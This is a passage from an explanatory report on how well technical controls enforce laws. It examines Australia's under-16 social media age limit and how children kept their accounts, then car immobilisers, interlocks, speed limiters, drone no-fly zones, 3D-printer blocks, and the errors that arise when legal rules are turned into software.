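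Social media companies can run age checks on their own servers, where users can't tamper with them, but they have no reliable record of a user's age. They have to rely on the birth date the user typed, a program that estimates age from a selfie, or an identity document. Before the rule took effect, eSafety told the platforms that a self-declared age would not be enough by itself.

### Counting accounts and counting children

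By mid-December 2025 the platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts, and by March 2026 they had blocked more than 300,000 others, according to Digital Watch's *Australia reviews compliance with under-16 social media age ban*. These figures count accounts rather than children, so a child with accounts on five platforms is counted five times, and a child who lost an account and opened another the next day still counts as a removal.

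eSafety had to survey parents to find out how many children had lost access. *Under the new age restrictions* (2026) draws on its survey of 898 parents of children aged 8 to 15, conducted between 19 January and 2 February 2026. The parents came from a probability-based panel, which recruits members at random instead of letting volunteers sign up. Mediaweek's *eSafety puts five social platforms on notice* reports that 49.7 percent of the parents said their child had an account on at least one platform before the rule took effect, and 31.3 percent said their child had one afterwards.

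That is a fall of more than a third. Yet about seven in ten parents whose child previously had an account on Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat or TikTok said the child still had it. Only 48.5 percent said the same of YouTube, which probably accounts for much of the overall fall.

Parents don't always know what their children do online, so eSafety also questions the children in its larger evaluation. In November and December 2025 it surveyed 4,121 children aged 10 to 16 and one parent of each. In March and April 2026 it surveyed 1,021 of these families again. The published results compare both sets of answers from 803 children, all of whom were still under 16 at the second survey.

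| Children aged 10 to 15 | Before the rule | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Had their own account on at least one | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Had a YouTube account | 33.2% | 23.3% |
| Had a Snapchat account | 28.6% | 23.3% |
| Had a TikTok account | 28.2% | 21.7% |
| Had an Instagram account | 21.6% | 19.3% |

The second row is the fairest measure of the rule, since the law forbids accounts. The share of children with an account fell by about a fifth, though the change for Instagram could be due to chance. The share who used a restricted platform fell by only about a twentieth.

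The gap between the two exists because many children who lost their accounts stayed on the platforms. Thirteen percent of the children had an account before the rule and no account three months later. This group included 10 percent of the whole sample who still used a restricted platform without an account of their own, and only 3 percent who had stopped. Another 5 percent of the sample had gained an account. About three in five children used social media at least once a day, both before and after the rule.

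The parents' answers changed more. Among children who had used social media in the previous four weeks, the share whose parents were unaware of it rose from 23.3 to 33.3 percent. Some of the decline that parents reported in January may therefore be due to parents knowing less about their children's use.

The evaluation has no comparison group of Australian children not covered by the law. The children it surveyed were also a few months older at the second survey, and older children use social media more, so the law may have had a slightly larger effect than the evaluation measured.

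Barnes and colleagues tried to isolate the law's effect with a regression discontinuity design, comparing adolescents just under 16 with others just over 16. The two groups should be much alike except that the law covers only the younger one. If the law works, social media use should jump at the sixteenth birthday. Among 408 adolescents, the researchers found no clear jump in daily use or time spent, and more than 85 percent of those under 16 still used a restricted platform.

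But they had planned the study to detect a difference of 45 percentage points in daily use, so they could easily have missed a modest effect. Daily use fell from 78 to 69 percent among 14- and 15-year-olds while it rose from 80 to 89 percent among those over 16, which may reflect such an effect. They also recruited many families through advertisements and their own contacts, so their participants may differ from other Australian families.

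A later survey suggests that little changed in the following months. According to Xinhua's *Australian teens report little change in social media use after under-16 ban* (2026), researchers from James Cook University and Deakin University questioned 136 teenagers aged 14 and 15 in July 2026. Of these, 57 had lost an account, but 105 had kept or created at least one. Their daily use was similar to that of another group in February 2024. The sample is small and the two groups contain different teenagers, so this is only rough evidence.

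### How did children keep their accounts?

In its three-month survey, eSafety asked 357 children who still had an account on a restricted platform why they still had one. They could give more than one reason.

| Reason for still having an account | Share of children |
|---|---|
| The platform had not asked them to verify their age | 50.2% |
| The account listed their age as 16 or over | 37.1% |
| The platform's check got their age wrong | 18.2% |
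| They used another trick, such as make-up or someone else's ID | 12.0% |
| Their parents helped them get around the check | 10.9% |
| They opened a new account after losing the old one | 8.5% |
| They used a VPN | 7.4% |
| A parent reported the account but the platform left it open | 4.1% |
| They appealed and the platform restored the account | 2.5% |

Using a VPN is the only item on the list that involves a technical tool. A VPN can make a user in Australia appear to be in a country without the age limit.

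Half of these children had not had to do anything, because at least one platform had never checked their age. Barnes and colleagues report a higher rate of checks, with about two-thirds of under-16s who used their own accounts having encountered one. But their figure includes requests to state one's own age. These were the most common kind of check, reported by 24 to 39 percent, while only 13 to 27 percent had uploaded a selfie.

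Some platforms also made it easier for children to pass their checks. *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026), a March compliance update from the regulator eSafety, describes platforms whose messages encouraged users to attempt an age check even though they had already given an age under 16. In some cases a child could then repeat the same check until it produced the answer "16 or over".

Even a fairly accurate age check can fail if children can retry it. Suppose a program that estimates age from a selfie wrongly passes a 14-year-old 10 percent of the time. If each attempt were independent, the child's chance of passing at least once would be about 41 percent in five attempts (1 − 0.9^5) and about 65 percent in ten. Real attempts are not independent, because the same face may fail every time, but a child can change the lighting, angle or make-up between attempts. Limiting attempts would help, although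 a wrongly rejected 17-year-old would then need another way to prove their age.

Platforms have a harder time preventing help from parents. A parent can show the camera their own face or lend a genuine document, and the check will correctly confirm that an adult is present, but it can't establish who will use the account afterwards.

In a survey by the Molly Rose Foundation, a British charity that campaigns for online safety, about 70 percent of children who still used restricted platforms said it was easy to get around the limits, according to The Independent's *The huge number of under-16s still using social media in Australia* (2026). De Filippi and Hassan's claim that only experts get around code does not describe these children. A child whose age is never checked can stay on a platform without effort or risk of a penalty, so even a very small benefit is reason enough to do so.

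Australian children might have managed harder workarounds if they had needed to. eSafety suggests that few used a VPN because few needed one, so the 7.4 percent figure doesn't show how many would use one if platforms checked everybody properly.

### Stricter checks in Britain and the United States

Since 25 July 2025, Britain's Online Safety Act has required sites that show pornography to use "highly effective" age checks, such as a facial age estimate or a photo ID. A visitor can no longer get in by ticking a box that says "I am over 18".

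Many people responded by using VPNs, which Australian children had rarely needed. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, estimated that daily users of VPN apps rose from about 650,000 before the deadline to more than 1.4 million in mid-August 2025. By November the number had fallen to about 900,000, which was still over a third more than before the checks.

These figures don't show how many of the new VPN users were children. Adults can lawfully watch pornography, but some may use a VPN to protect their privacy rather than give a website a photograph or a passport. A rise in VPN use can therefore reflect adults' distrust of the checks as well as children's evasion of them.

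American states began requiring age checks for pornography in 2023, but not all at once, so researchers could compare states with and without a law. In *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (2025), Lang and colleagues used Google's data on how often people search for particular terms. To estimate what people in each state with a law would have searched for without it, they built a "synthetic control", a weighted mixture of other states whose earlier searches had followed the same pattern.

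Three months after the laws took effect, searches for Pornhub, the largest site that complied, were 51 percent lower than the estimate. Searches for the leading site that did not comply were 48.1 percent higher, and searches for VPNs were 23.6 percent higher.

The percentages measure searches rather than visits, and each has a different baseline, so subtracting one from another doesn't show how many people stopped watching. Google's figures also mix adults with children. Still, the study suggests that people can get around a check by typing the name of a different website, which takes even less skill than using a VPN. An excellent check still controls only the site that uses it, and competitors that ignore the law can gain the visitors it turns away.

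A child who loses a social media account will find it harder to switch platforms than to switch video sites, because a video is much the same on any site but the child's friends may all be on Snapchat. Even so, eSafety found that in Australia the share of children using Pinterest, which was not on the list of ten restricted platforms, rose from 16.6 to 21.8 percent, and more children used messaging services every day. Use of Reddit also rose, from 6.1 to 9.4 percent, although it is restricted. Children's tastes also change from season to season, so the rule may not have caused these increases.

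According to Barnes and colleagues, the British government announced plans in June 2026 to stop social media platforms from offering services to under-16s. The plans broadly follow Australia's approach, with additional restrictions. If Britain makes platforms check every user's age, it may learn how many children will use a VPN to reach their friends.

### What would make a platform check harder?

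A platform loses users when it enforces the age limit well, so it has little reason to be strict, just as the makers of DVD players had little reason to enforce region codes. A strict check removes children who see advertisements now and may remain users for decades, and it annoys adults who don't want to prove their age. Only the prospect of a penalty or public anger gives the platform a reason to enforce the limit.

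If a hypothetical platform has 500,000 under-age accounts, a single fine of A$49.5 million comes to A$99 per account. If the platform thinks it has a 20 percent chance of paying, the expected penalty is about A$20 per account. A company that expects to earn more than that from each child has a financial reason to do as little as it thinks a court will accept. Because "reasonable steps" is a standard rather than a precise rule, nobody knows exactly what the minimum is until a court has decided a case.

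In March 2026, the regulator first named platforms it suspected of non-compliance. In *Five social media platforms flagged for compliance issues*, eSafety expressed "significant concerns" about Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube, and said it was gathering evidence for possible enforcement. The Australian Government also criticised platforms for doing too little to stop children who had lost an account from immediately opening another.

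In June the government announced it would double the maximum fine to A$99 million. AdNews' *Penalties doubled for breaches of social media age ban* (2026) adds that the commissioner would gain the power to demand documents from the platforms and from other firms, such as app stores and age-check suppliers. The document power may matter more than the larger fine, because a regulator can see from outside that a 13-year-old has an account but needs internal records to show that the company could reasonably have prevented it.

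Reports differ on whether the higher fine is already in force. In October, InternetUA's *Австралія готує судові позови проти Facebook, TikTok та YouTube* (2026), citing Bloomberg, gave the doubled maximum as A$109.2 million, while an Associated Press report in November still gave A$49.5 million.

By late October, more than ten months after the rule took effect, the commissioner was still preparing the first court case. "She's now using those powers to prepare her case," said the communications minister, Anika Wells, as quoted by Stanciuc (2026) in *Australia set to sue Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube, Bloomberg reports*. Meanwhile, private claimants had filed a class action against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. De Guzman (2026), in *Meta Sued in Australia Over Alleged Harm to Children*, describes it as a separate lawsuit over harm to children rather than breaches of the age limit.

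The law is also being challenged in court. ABC News' *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children* (2026) reports that seven judges heard two challenges over two days in early November. The Digital Freedom Project, a rights group in Sydney, argues that the law violates the freedom of political communication implied in Australia's constitution. Reddit also raises privacy concerns and says it does not belong in the same category as the other platforms.

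### Is it too early to judge the rule?

Supporters of the rule blame these results on the platforms, not on the idea of an age limit. Louise Holly, a policy researcher at the University of Geneva, called the findings of Barnes and colleagues worrying but cautioned against treating them as children's failure to comply. In a passage quoted in Sky News' *Worrying study shows Australia's social media ban has made no meaningful difference* (2026), she wrote that the law was meant to change "the practices of selected social media platforms", not children's habits.

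The Age Verification Providers Association similarly argues in *BMJ publishes research confirming age assurance is not being deployed in Australia* that platforms had barely switched the checks on, so nobody has yet tested the law properly. The association represents companies that sell age checks, but eSafety's figures support its description of the facts. Half the children who still had accounts had not faced a check on at least one platform.

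That is a good defence of the technology but a weaker defence of the law. Legislators chose to rely on companies that lose users when they comply, and a slow or uncertain penalty is a flaw in that choice. They can fix it without abandoning the age limit, and have begun to do so by raising the fine and giving the regulator access to internal records.

A second reply is that the rule will work mainly by changing what families regard as normal. The eSafety Commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, said in a statement that the effects would probably be "generational" and that some might take years to appear. A parent can more easily refuse a 12-year-old an account if other parents refuse too, and children lose less by staying away if their friends are also absent. Unlike a technical barrier, such a norm could work even where the platform never checks a child's age.

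Its three-month survey somewhat supports this. The share of children who agreed that most children their age use social media fell from 85.1 to 74.0 percent, and the share who thought those without it were missing out fell from 43.3 to 36.3 percent. Fewer parents felt pressure to conform to what other parents allowed (17.3 percent, compared with 22.6 percent).

Beliefs about other children's use fell by 11 percentage points, while actual use of the restricted platforms fell by about four. Children may have assumed from the news that their classmates had left. If so, the belief could become true as children who think nobody is there lose interest, but they could also stop believing it once they notice that their friends still have accounts. A less hopeful possibility is that children have learned to keep quiet about their use, which would fit the growing share of parents who don't know about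 it.

iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (2026) reports that the government has compared the rule to the minimum drinking age. Teenagers get hold of alcohol, often from parents or older friends, and few people conclude that shops should sell it to them. But a shop assistant who doubts a customer's age is expected to ask for proof before selling alcohol, and a child who fails that check can't keep trying until the assistant says yes.

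## Do built-in limits on cars, drones and printers prevent offences?

The engine immobiliser, which stops a car from starting without its coded key, is an unusually favourable case for technical prevention. The car's owner wants it to work, and the carmaker has no commercial reason to want it to fail, unlike a social media company, which loses users if it enforces an age limit well. Breath-test locks, speed limiters and the limits on drones and 3D printers restrain the owner, who may look for a way around them.

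### Thirty-four immobilisers for each theft prevented

An immobiliser blocks the engine's electrical circuits until it receives a code from a chip in the key. The European Union required one in every new passenger car from October 1998. Carmakers began preparing earlier, and in the Netherlands the share of new cars with an immobiliser rose from about 20 percent in 1994 to 100 percent in 1998.

Van Ours and Vollaard (2013), in *The Engine Immobilizer*, treated this jump as a natural experiment, because whether a car had the device depended on when it was built, not on how much thieves wanted it. They used Dutch records of stolen cars from 1995 to 2008 to compare theft rates with and without an immobiliser within each of 24 models, from the Suzuki Alto to the BMW 5-series. They also controlled for the car's age and for yearly changes in theft that affected all models.

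*The engine immobiliser* (2016), as published in the *Economic Journal*, estimates that the device cut car theft by 40 percent. Before the mandate, thieves stole about 1 in 200 Dutch cars each year, a risk of about 7 percent over a car's life of 14.5 years. Cutting that risk by 40 percent prevents one theft for every 34 cars. At €50 per immobiliser, each prevented theft cost about €1,700. Estimates collected by van Ours and Vollaard put the cost to society of a vehicle theft at €5,000 to €12,000, so the mandate was good value even though most of the cars would never have been stolen.

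The 40 percent already allows for displacement, where thieves switch to older cars. They could easily recognise a Peugeot 205, for example, which never had an immobiliser as standard. Theft of motorcycles, another obvious target, did not rise. In the 2013 version, cars with immobilisers had a theft rate 72 percent below that of cars without them, partly because theft of the unprotected cars had risen by 26 percent. Subtracting that rise leaves a 46 percent fall in theft of the protected cars. These figures treat logarithmic estimates as percentages, which overstates large falls, and an exact conversion reduces the 46 percent to about 37 percent.

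Cheap cars benefited the most. The estimated effect was about twice as large for small cars as for bigger ones, and for executive cars it was too small to distinguish from zero. The likely reason, according to police investigators, is that people who steal a cheap car often just want a joyride or a way home after a night out, and they give up easily. Professionals steal expensive cars to sell, and some of them switched to burgling houses for the keys.

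In *The great American car crime decline*, Farrell (2025) argues that the Dutch estimate is too low. About a fifth of Dutch cars already had immobilisers when the data began, the Dutch study left out luxury and sports cars, and it measured displacement while thieves could still find plenty of unprotected cars. In Farrell's analysis of American data, thefts of cars with immobilisers fell by 80 percent relative to a matched control group.

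Farrell's claim that immobilisers also explain the whole fall in American car theft, about 80 percent between 1990 and 2020, is harder to accept. Van Ours and Vollaard estimate that only about a third of American cars had an immobiliser in 2010, so the argument holds only if manufacturers protected the most frequently stolen models first. In Australia, theft of older cars fell at the same time as theft of new ones. Farrell attributes this to a national programme that added immobilisers to older cars, but an Australian study credited immobilisers with only about half the decline. The evidence that immobilisers reduce theft at all is much stronger, since 15 of the 16 studies in a 2015 review found that they did.

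### Keyless theft and a law against equipment

The immobiliser resisted thieves for about ten years. Then, according to van Ours and Vollaard, some thieves found a way to disable it, though this took considerable preparation and technical knowledge. Many newer cars unlock and start when the key is nearby, and thieves with specialist electronic equipment have learned to steal these cars without the key.

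*Motorists face five years in prison for breaking new driving laws* (Visavadia, 2026) reports a Metropolitan Police estimate that such equipment plays a part in about 60 percent of car thefts in London. Thatcham Research, a British centre that tests vehicle security for insurers, attributes most UK vehicle thefts to organised gangs (*Thatcham Research welcomes new offences on car theft tech devices*, Insurance Edge, 2026). A gang can buy the equipment instead of building it, but has to use it on every car it steals, whereas a film pirate has to break a film's copy protection only once.

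The British government responded with the Crime and Policing Act 2026, which makes it an offence to possess, import, make, adapt or supply a device for stealing cars. Previously it was illegal to use such a device to steal a car but not to own one, according to Auto Express' *Keyless car theft devices outlawed at last*. The government's factsheet for the *Crime and Policing Bill* (2025) gives a maximum sentence of five years in prison.

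This goes further than the American ban on circumvention tools for films and games, which covers supplying a tool but not possessing one. It also lets the police intervene before a theft. But it is still ex-post enforcement, because the police have to find the device.

A ban on possession can catch people with a good reason to own the equipment, so the Act allows a defence. NVCRP's *New legislation strengthens action against keyless vehicle theft*, from a partnership of British police and industry, gives police work, approved security testing and vehicle development as legitimate purposes. Under section 150 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a defendant only has to produce enough evidence to raise the issue, and the prosecution must then disprove the defence beyond reasonable doubt, although some press coverage suggests that suspects must prove their innocence.

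Auto Express and NVCRP both reported that the devices were already illegal. But in July 2026 the official text still marked section 150 as not in force, and the law firm DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* listed the vehicle-theft measures among those awaiting a start date.

### Breath tests before the engine starts

An alcohol interlock requires the driver to blow into a mouthpiece before the car will start. Courts and licensing agencies usually impose it on people convicted of drink-driving. A sober friend could blow instead, so the device also requires random tests while the engine is running. It logs every attempt, according to *Alcohol ignition interlocks may stop repeat drink driving offences*, a review by Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical and public-health evidence.

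Drivers reoffend much less while an ignition interlock is in the car. In a randomised trial, drivers with an interlock were about 36 percent as likely to reoffend as those without one (95 percent confidence interval 21 to 63 percent). Safety+Health's *Ignition interlocks reduce alcohol-impaired driving* reports that a review of 15 studies by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found a median of 67 percent fewer re-arrests among drivers with interlocks than among drivers with suspended licences. Three of those studies also looked at crashes and suggested that alcohol-related ones fell.

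Most of the evidence shows that re-arrest rates return to about the level of the comparison groups once an interlock is removed. A study of first offenders in New Mexico found a lasting difference. *Interlock Devices for All DUI Offenders* (2018), an advocacy group's summary of the research, reports that participants reoffended 61 percent less than offenders who never had an interlock while the device was installed, and 39 percent less after its removal. Offenders who join a programme may be more willing to change than those who stay out of it, which could explain some or all of the later difference.

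The return to old habits makes sense if the interlock only removes the option of driving drunk. It leaves the driver's taste for alcohol and need for a car unchanged. Once the device is removed, the driver faces the same temptation as before and the same expected penalty as any other convicted drink-driver.

The interlock prevented offences for a time, but drivers who had once had one went on to reoffend about as often as those in the comparison groups, who had faced ordinary punishment. This does not show that ordinary punishment deters people for longer.

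The number of offences an alcohol interlock prevents depends heavily on how long it stays in the car. Suppose 10 of every 100 convicted drivers would reoffend each year, and an interlock prevents two-thirds of those offences. Fitting it for one year prevents about 7 offences per 100 drivers, and fitting it for three years prevents about 20. The authorities could also check the device's log and remove it only after a driver has gone several months without a failed test. Early removal is not a problem with an immobiliser, which stays in place until the owner scraps the car.

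Few offenders take part in interlock programmes, which limits their effect on road deaths. An interlock also can't stop someone from driving a different car.

### Speed limits that a driver can and cannot override

Since July 2024 every new car sold in the European Union has had to include intelligent speed assistance, which detects the local speed limit. Manufacturers can choose whether the car responds to speeding with a warning sound, vibration or pressure against the driver's foot, or reduced power. The driver can always override the system by pressing the accelerator harder, or switch it off until the next time the car starts.

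Drivers can override the system, so a mistaken map can't hold a car at 30 km/h on a motorway, and a driver can accelerate out of danger. The override also lets someone deliberately drive at 160 km/h, so the system mainly helps people who have not noticed their speed.

American states have taken almost the opposite approach, with much stricter devices for a few drivers. WTOP's *New Virginia law lets judges put the brakes on extreme speeders* describes a demonstration in which the driver pressed the accelerator to the floor. An alarm sounded and the car stayed at 25 miles an hour on one street and 45 on another. Such programmes target drivers with several speeding citations or a record of driving above 100 miles an hour, according to the National Conference of State Legislatures' *Hard Stops for Super Speeders* (2026).

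The laws differ in whom they cover and how strict they are:

- Washington, D.C., passed the country's first such law, according to GHSA, the association of state highway safety offices. It covers drivers who face suspension of their licence. They pay for the device themselves, but Governing reports that the District pays for those who are too poor.
- Virginia became the first state to put its programme fully into effect, on 1 July 2026. Insurance Journal's *Virginia Bill Requires Speed Limiting Devices on Reckless Drivers' Cars* (2025) reports that courts must order a limiter for anyone convicted of reckless driving at more than 100 miles an hour, whereas WTOP describes this as the judge's choice.
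- New York's law, signed in 2026, applies to drivers caught speeding 16 times in 12 months in New York City. They must keep the device for at least a year, or two years for a second offence within ten years, according to Global NCAP's *New York mandates ISA for "super-speeders"*.
- Washington state's law starts in January 2029. Land Line, a magazine for truck drivers, reports that it will let drivers override the limiter three times a month.

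Maryland's legislature passed a similar law in April 2026. According to BGR's *Multiple US States Are Considering Mandating Speed-Limiting Devices*, Georgia's governor vetoed one in 2025, and California's governor vetoed a requirement for all new cars, modelled on Europe's, in 2024. California's legislators then turned to a narrower bill for repeat speeders.

The best American figure comes from a trial in New York City's own vehicles, where speed assistance reduced speeding by 64 percent, according to Nolo's *Intelligent Speed Assistance Laws*. City employees driving their employer's cars have less reason to resist the technology than someone with 16 speeding tickets, but a repeat speeder has far more speeding to prevent. The state programmes are too new to show which of these differences matters more.

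Supporters compare speed limiters with licence suspension, which works only if the driver stops driving. Fortune reports that Mari Leavitt, who sponsored Washington state's law, cites studies showing that about three-quarters of people who lose their licences drive anyway. With a limiter, they could still get to work, but more slowly. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (*Intelligent speed assistance in Washington*, 2026) describes the device as a tool for drivers who have not changed their behaviour despite repeated enforcement, and objects that escalating fines are hardest on people with low incomes. The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, which represents truck drivers, says better training for all drivers would greatly improve safety.

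Emily Gallagher, a member of the New York State Assembly, told Governing that the purpose is "getting drivers to change their behavior" rather than punishing them. The evidence on interlocks gives little reason to expect that change to last once the device is removed. New York's longer periods for repeat offenders therefore make more sense as a way to prevent speeding for longer than as a way to teach drivers to slow down.

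### DJI swaps no-fly zones for warnings

DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the consumer drone market, used to build no-fly zones into its software. Near a major airport, for example, a drone would not take off unless the pilot got permission to unlock it. In January 2025 DJI replaced these zones in the United States with warnings that pilots could dismiss.

DJI argued that pilots are responsible for where they fly and that American regulators had never required it to block them. The zones had also wrongly blocked emergency crews and inspectors with official permission to fly, who could lose time asking a private company to unlock their drones. Most drones in the United States must now broadcast their position and that of the pilot or the take-off point, so the authorities have a better chance of finding someone who breaks the rules.

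Critics replied that the zones had mainly stopped people who did not know the rules. Brendan Schulman, formerly DJI's head of policy, warned that the change could have an enormous effect on such pilots. A person who flies near a runway by mistake may be easy to trace afterwards, but by then the drone may already have hit an aircraft.

A few days before the change, a drone struck a firefighting plane over Los Angeles and made a hole in its wing. The pilot agreed to plead guilty to a federal offence. His lawyers said he had relied on the drone's no-fly software, which had failed to stop him. The accident shows that the old system had gaps, and perhaps that a built-in limit can make people less careful about checking the rules.

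### Can a printer recognise a gun part?

In early 2026 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, and legislators in California and Washington state proposed requiring 3D printers to have software that blocks the printing of gun parts. It would check each design before printing and stop the job if it detected one.

Supporters of built-in limits on 3D printers argue that ordinary enforcement works badly against printed guns. Someone banned from buying a gun can print parts at home without a seller or a background check, and the finished weapon has no serial number for the police to trace. The printer may be the last point of control before the weapon exists.

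Opponents, who include hobbyists and digital-rights groups, doubt that software can tell what a part is for. Many photocopiers block copying of banknotes, which are easy to detect because central banks print a machine-readable pattern on them. Gun parts carry no such pattern, and some look much like ordinary brackets, tubes and handles. Opponents also worry that printers would have to send designs to a company's server for checking, which would expose private work, and that the law could restrict the open-source software that many owners use.

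Even a very accurate check for gun parts on 3D printers could block far more lawful objects than gun parts, because so few people print guns. Suppose that 100 of every 10 million print jobs are gun parts, and that the check catches 95 percent of them but wrongly stops 0.1 percent of everything else. It would block 95 gun parts and about 10,000 lawful objects. Manufacturers could reduce the wrongful blocks by stopping only close matches to known gun designs, but the check would then miss more gun parts.

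The 95 percent figure is also a high estimate, because people who want to make a gun can avoid the check by using an older printer, buying one in another state or building one from parts. Someone whose printer blocks a replacement door handle is less likely to go to that trouble.

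## What is lost when a legal rule is written as code?

A 3D printer that blocks gun parts has to identify them by their shape, while a court could also consider what the person meant to do with the part. Many laws depend on facts such as a person's purpose or how careful they were. Before a machine can enforce such a law, a programmer has to replace those facts with something the machine can measure.

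### Rules and standards

Lawyers distinguish between rules and standards. A rule, such as a speed limit of 50 km/h, fixes its conditions in advance, while a standard, such as a duty to drive with reasonable care, leaves them for someone to judge later. The speed limit is easy to apply, and drivers know exactly what it allows. But it penalises a careful driver who does 52 on an empty road and not a reckless one who does 48 past a school in fog. A judge who applies the standard can get both cases right, but needs more time and evidence, and drivers can't be sure beforehand what the judge will decide.

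Software needs rules. Grimmelmann puts it at the extreme end of the scale from flexible standards to strict rules, because nobody exercises discretion when a program makes a decision. Even an ordinary legal rule may be too vague for a programmer. To program a gate that enforces "No vehicles in the park", for example, someone has to decide whether a child's electric scooter is a vehicle.

Some activities suit exact rules. In an online auction, the highest bid at closing time wins, and a program can apply that rule as well as any auctioneer. Exceptions are harder to write as code. *The Rule of Law or Robots* argues that no legal text, however elaborate, can list every circumstance that ought to excuse someone, so a literal reading of any law will sometimes give the wrong result. A judge who notices this can often find a way around the literal reading, but a program will follow it unless the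 programmer thought of the exception.

### Can software recognise fair use?

Copy-protection software would have to apply a standard to avoid wrongful blocks in the United States, where copyright law allows fair use. The statute tells courts to consider four factors:

- the purpose of the use, including whether it is commercial or educational
- the nature of the original work
- how much of the work the person used, and how important that part was
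- the effect on the market for the original

Congress did not say how much weight courts should give each factor when deciding whether copying is fair use. In 1984 the Supreme Court decided that people could record entire television programmes at home to watch later. A year later it decided that a magazine had infringed copyright by printing about 300 words from former President Gerald Ford's unpublished memoirs, partly because they were among the most important passages in the book. No fixed limit on the amount copied would give the right answer in both cases.

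The e-book licence described earlier let a borrower copy 10,000 characters. The app can't determine the purpose of a copy, or its effect on the market, which depends on what other people buy later. A provider can choose a limit that suits most readers, but that limit replaces fair use. It stops a reviewer with a good reason to copy 12,000 characters and lets someone with no lawful excuse copy 9,000.

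An AI model could do better than a character count, because it can recognise a review as criticism. It would still have to guess at facts outside the file, and its maker would have to choose the confidence level at which it blocks a copy. Judges also disagree about fair use, so difficult cases may have no agreed answer to test the model against.

### Fifty-two programs for the same drive

A speed limit looks much easier to turn into code, since it is already a number. Lisa Shay of the US military academy at West Point and three colleagues tested this in an experiment they presented in 2013. They gave 52 programmers the same driving data and asked each to write a program that would issue mock speeding tickets.

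According to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013), the programmers were third-year computer science students and had two weeks. One file held speeds from the on-board computer of a commuter's Toyota Prius, and another held realistic speed limits for the route. The students worked separately, with three sets of instructions:

- One group had to implement the letter of the law.
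- Another had to implement its intent, which could mean tolerating minor breaches.
- A third received a detailed written specification that a computer scientist and a lawyer had checked.

Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?* reports that, for the same hour-long commute, programs written by different people issued anywhere from no tickets to one for every sensor reading above the speed limit. If a sensor took a reading every second, a driver who spent five minutes slightly over the limit could receive 300 tickets, one ticket or none, depending on the program.

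The students had to decide whether consecutive readings were one offence or many, and whether a longer breach was more serious. Police officers with speed guns rarely face these questions, because they don't measure a car continuously. The students also had to choose a tolerance. On hilly roads, the car went over the speed limit even with its cruise control set to the limit, so a program with no tolerance would have fined a driver who was trying to obey.

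Programmers therefore make legal choices, even when the law sets a number and the data are exact. A legislature or a police chief would normally decide how much speeding to tolerate, and the public could hold them responsible for it. The makers of speed limiters face similar choices, since a limiter must cut power at an exact speed and after an exact delay.

According to Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013), almost none of the students would have wanted to drive on roads policed by their own programs. One said she would if she could add a secret exception for herself. Shay and colleagues recommended that a committee set standards for automated enforcement and that the code be open to inspection.

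### Does it help to add a lawyer?

The West Point students had no legal training, so one natural remedy is to add a lawyer to the team. Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Code-ifying the Law*, using part of the American bankruptcy statute. They asked 15 teams to build a web tool that would show people which of their debts bankruptcy could cancel. Nine teams had only computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with an advanced law student.

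Only one team of each kind got the basic structure of the law right. Some of the computer scientists wrongly concluded that anyone who had ever paid child support could not file for bankruptcy. The law students generally understood the statute, but their outlines and diagrams left gaps, which their partners filled by guessing.

The statute also contains a standard, which lets a court cancel a student loan if repaying it would cause "undue hardship". Six of the nine computer science teams asked users whether they would suffer undue hardship, which left the hardest question to the people who had come for advice. All six mixed teams recognised the problem. Five solved it by making the law stricter in their code, and the sixth told users to consult a lawyer.

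Courts consider, among other things, whether repayment would leave the debtor without a minimal standard of living. Many of the law students replaced this test with the federal poverty line, because a program can easily compare someone's income with a fixed amount. But judges have cancelled loans for people above that line, and have allowed debtors to spend a little on recreation, such as television or a pet. The tools would have classed some of these people as ineligible, although no legislature or court had decided to treat debtors more harshly.

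Fifteen of the 19 computer scientists, but none of the law students, were willing to let court clerks use their tool to decide real cases. The teams were small and the participants were students, so professional developers with more time might make fewer mistakes. But Escher and colleagues also cite errors in systems that governments used. Colorado's benefits system, for instance, asked people applying for food assistance whether they were "beggars", a word that did not appear in the law.

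### One million uploads

Even if programmers agree on what a law means, a small error rate can affect many people. Suppose people upload 1,000,000 videos to a platform and 1 percent of them infringe copyright. A filter that catches 95 percent of the infringing videos and wrongly stops 1 percent of the others would block 9,500 infringing videos and 9,900 lawful ones.

| | Uploads | Blocked | Let through |
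|---|---|---|---|
| Unlawful | 10,000 | 9,500 | 500 |
| Lawful | 990,000 | 9,900 | 980,100 |
| **Total** | **1,000,000** | **19,400** | **980,600** |

The filter makes the right decision about 99 percent of the uploads, yet 51 percent of the videos it blocks are lawful. As with the printers, this happens because lawful items far outnumber unlawful ones. If 10 percent of the uploads were unlawful, the same filter would block 95,000 unlawful videos and 9,000 lawful ones, so about 9 percent of its blocks would be mistakes. A company that advertises a filter as "99 percent accurate" therefore tells its customers very little about what share of its blocks will be wrongful.

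### Two and a half billion claims on YouTube

The largest working example is Content ID, which YouTube launched in 2007. Copyright owners supply reference copies of their works, and YouTube compares new uploads with them. When it finds a match, it makes a claim on the video and, depending on the policy the owner has chosen, blocks the video, gives the owner its advertising revenue or just tracks how many people watch it.

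Content ID made about 2.5 billion claims in 2025, 14 percent more than the year before, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*. In more than 90 percent of cases, the copyright owner left the video online and took the advertising revenue. A mistaken claim is therefore more likely to cost the uploader money than to block the video, so the blocks in the invented example are not directly comparable to most Content ID claims.

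Uploaders disputed 12,840,608 claims, or 0.51 percent of the total, and won 67.42 percent of those disputes, or about 8.7 million. If every undisputed claim were correct, about 0.35 percent of all claims would be wrong. This figure is uncertain because an uploader can win when the owner fails to reply in time. We also can't assume that two-thirds of the undisputed claims were wrong, because people with strong cases are more likely to dispute.

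But a low dispute rate doesn't show that mistakes are rare. In the example of a million uploads, suppose only 5 percent of people complained when their lawful videos were blocked. The platform would receive 495 complaints about 19,400 blocks, a rate of 2.6 percent, even though more than half of the blocks were wrong.

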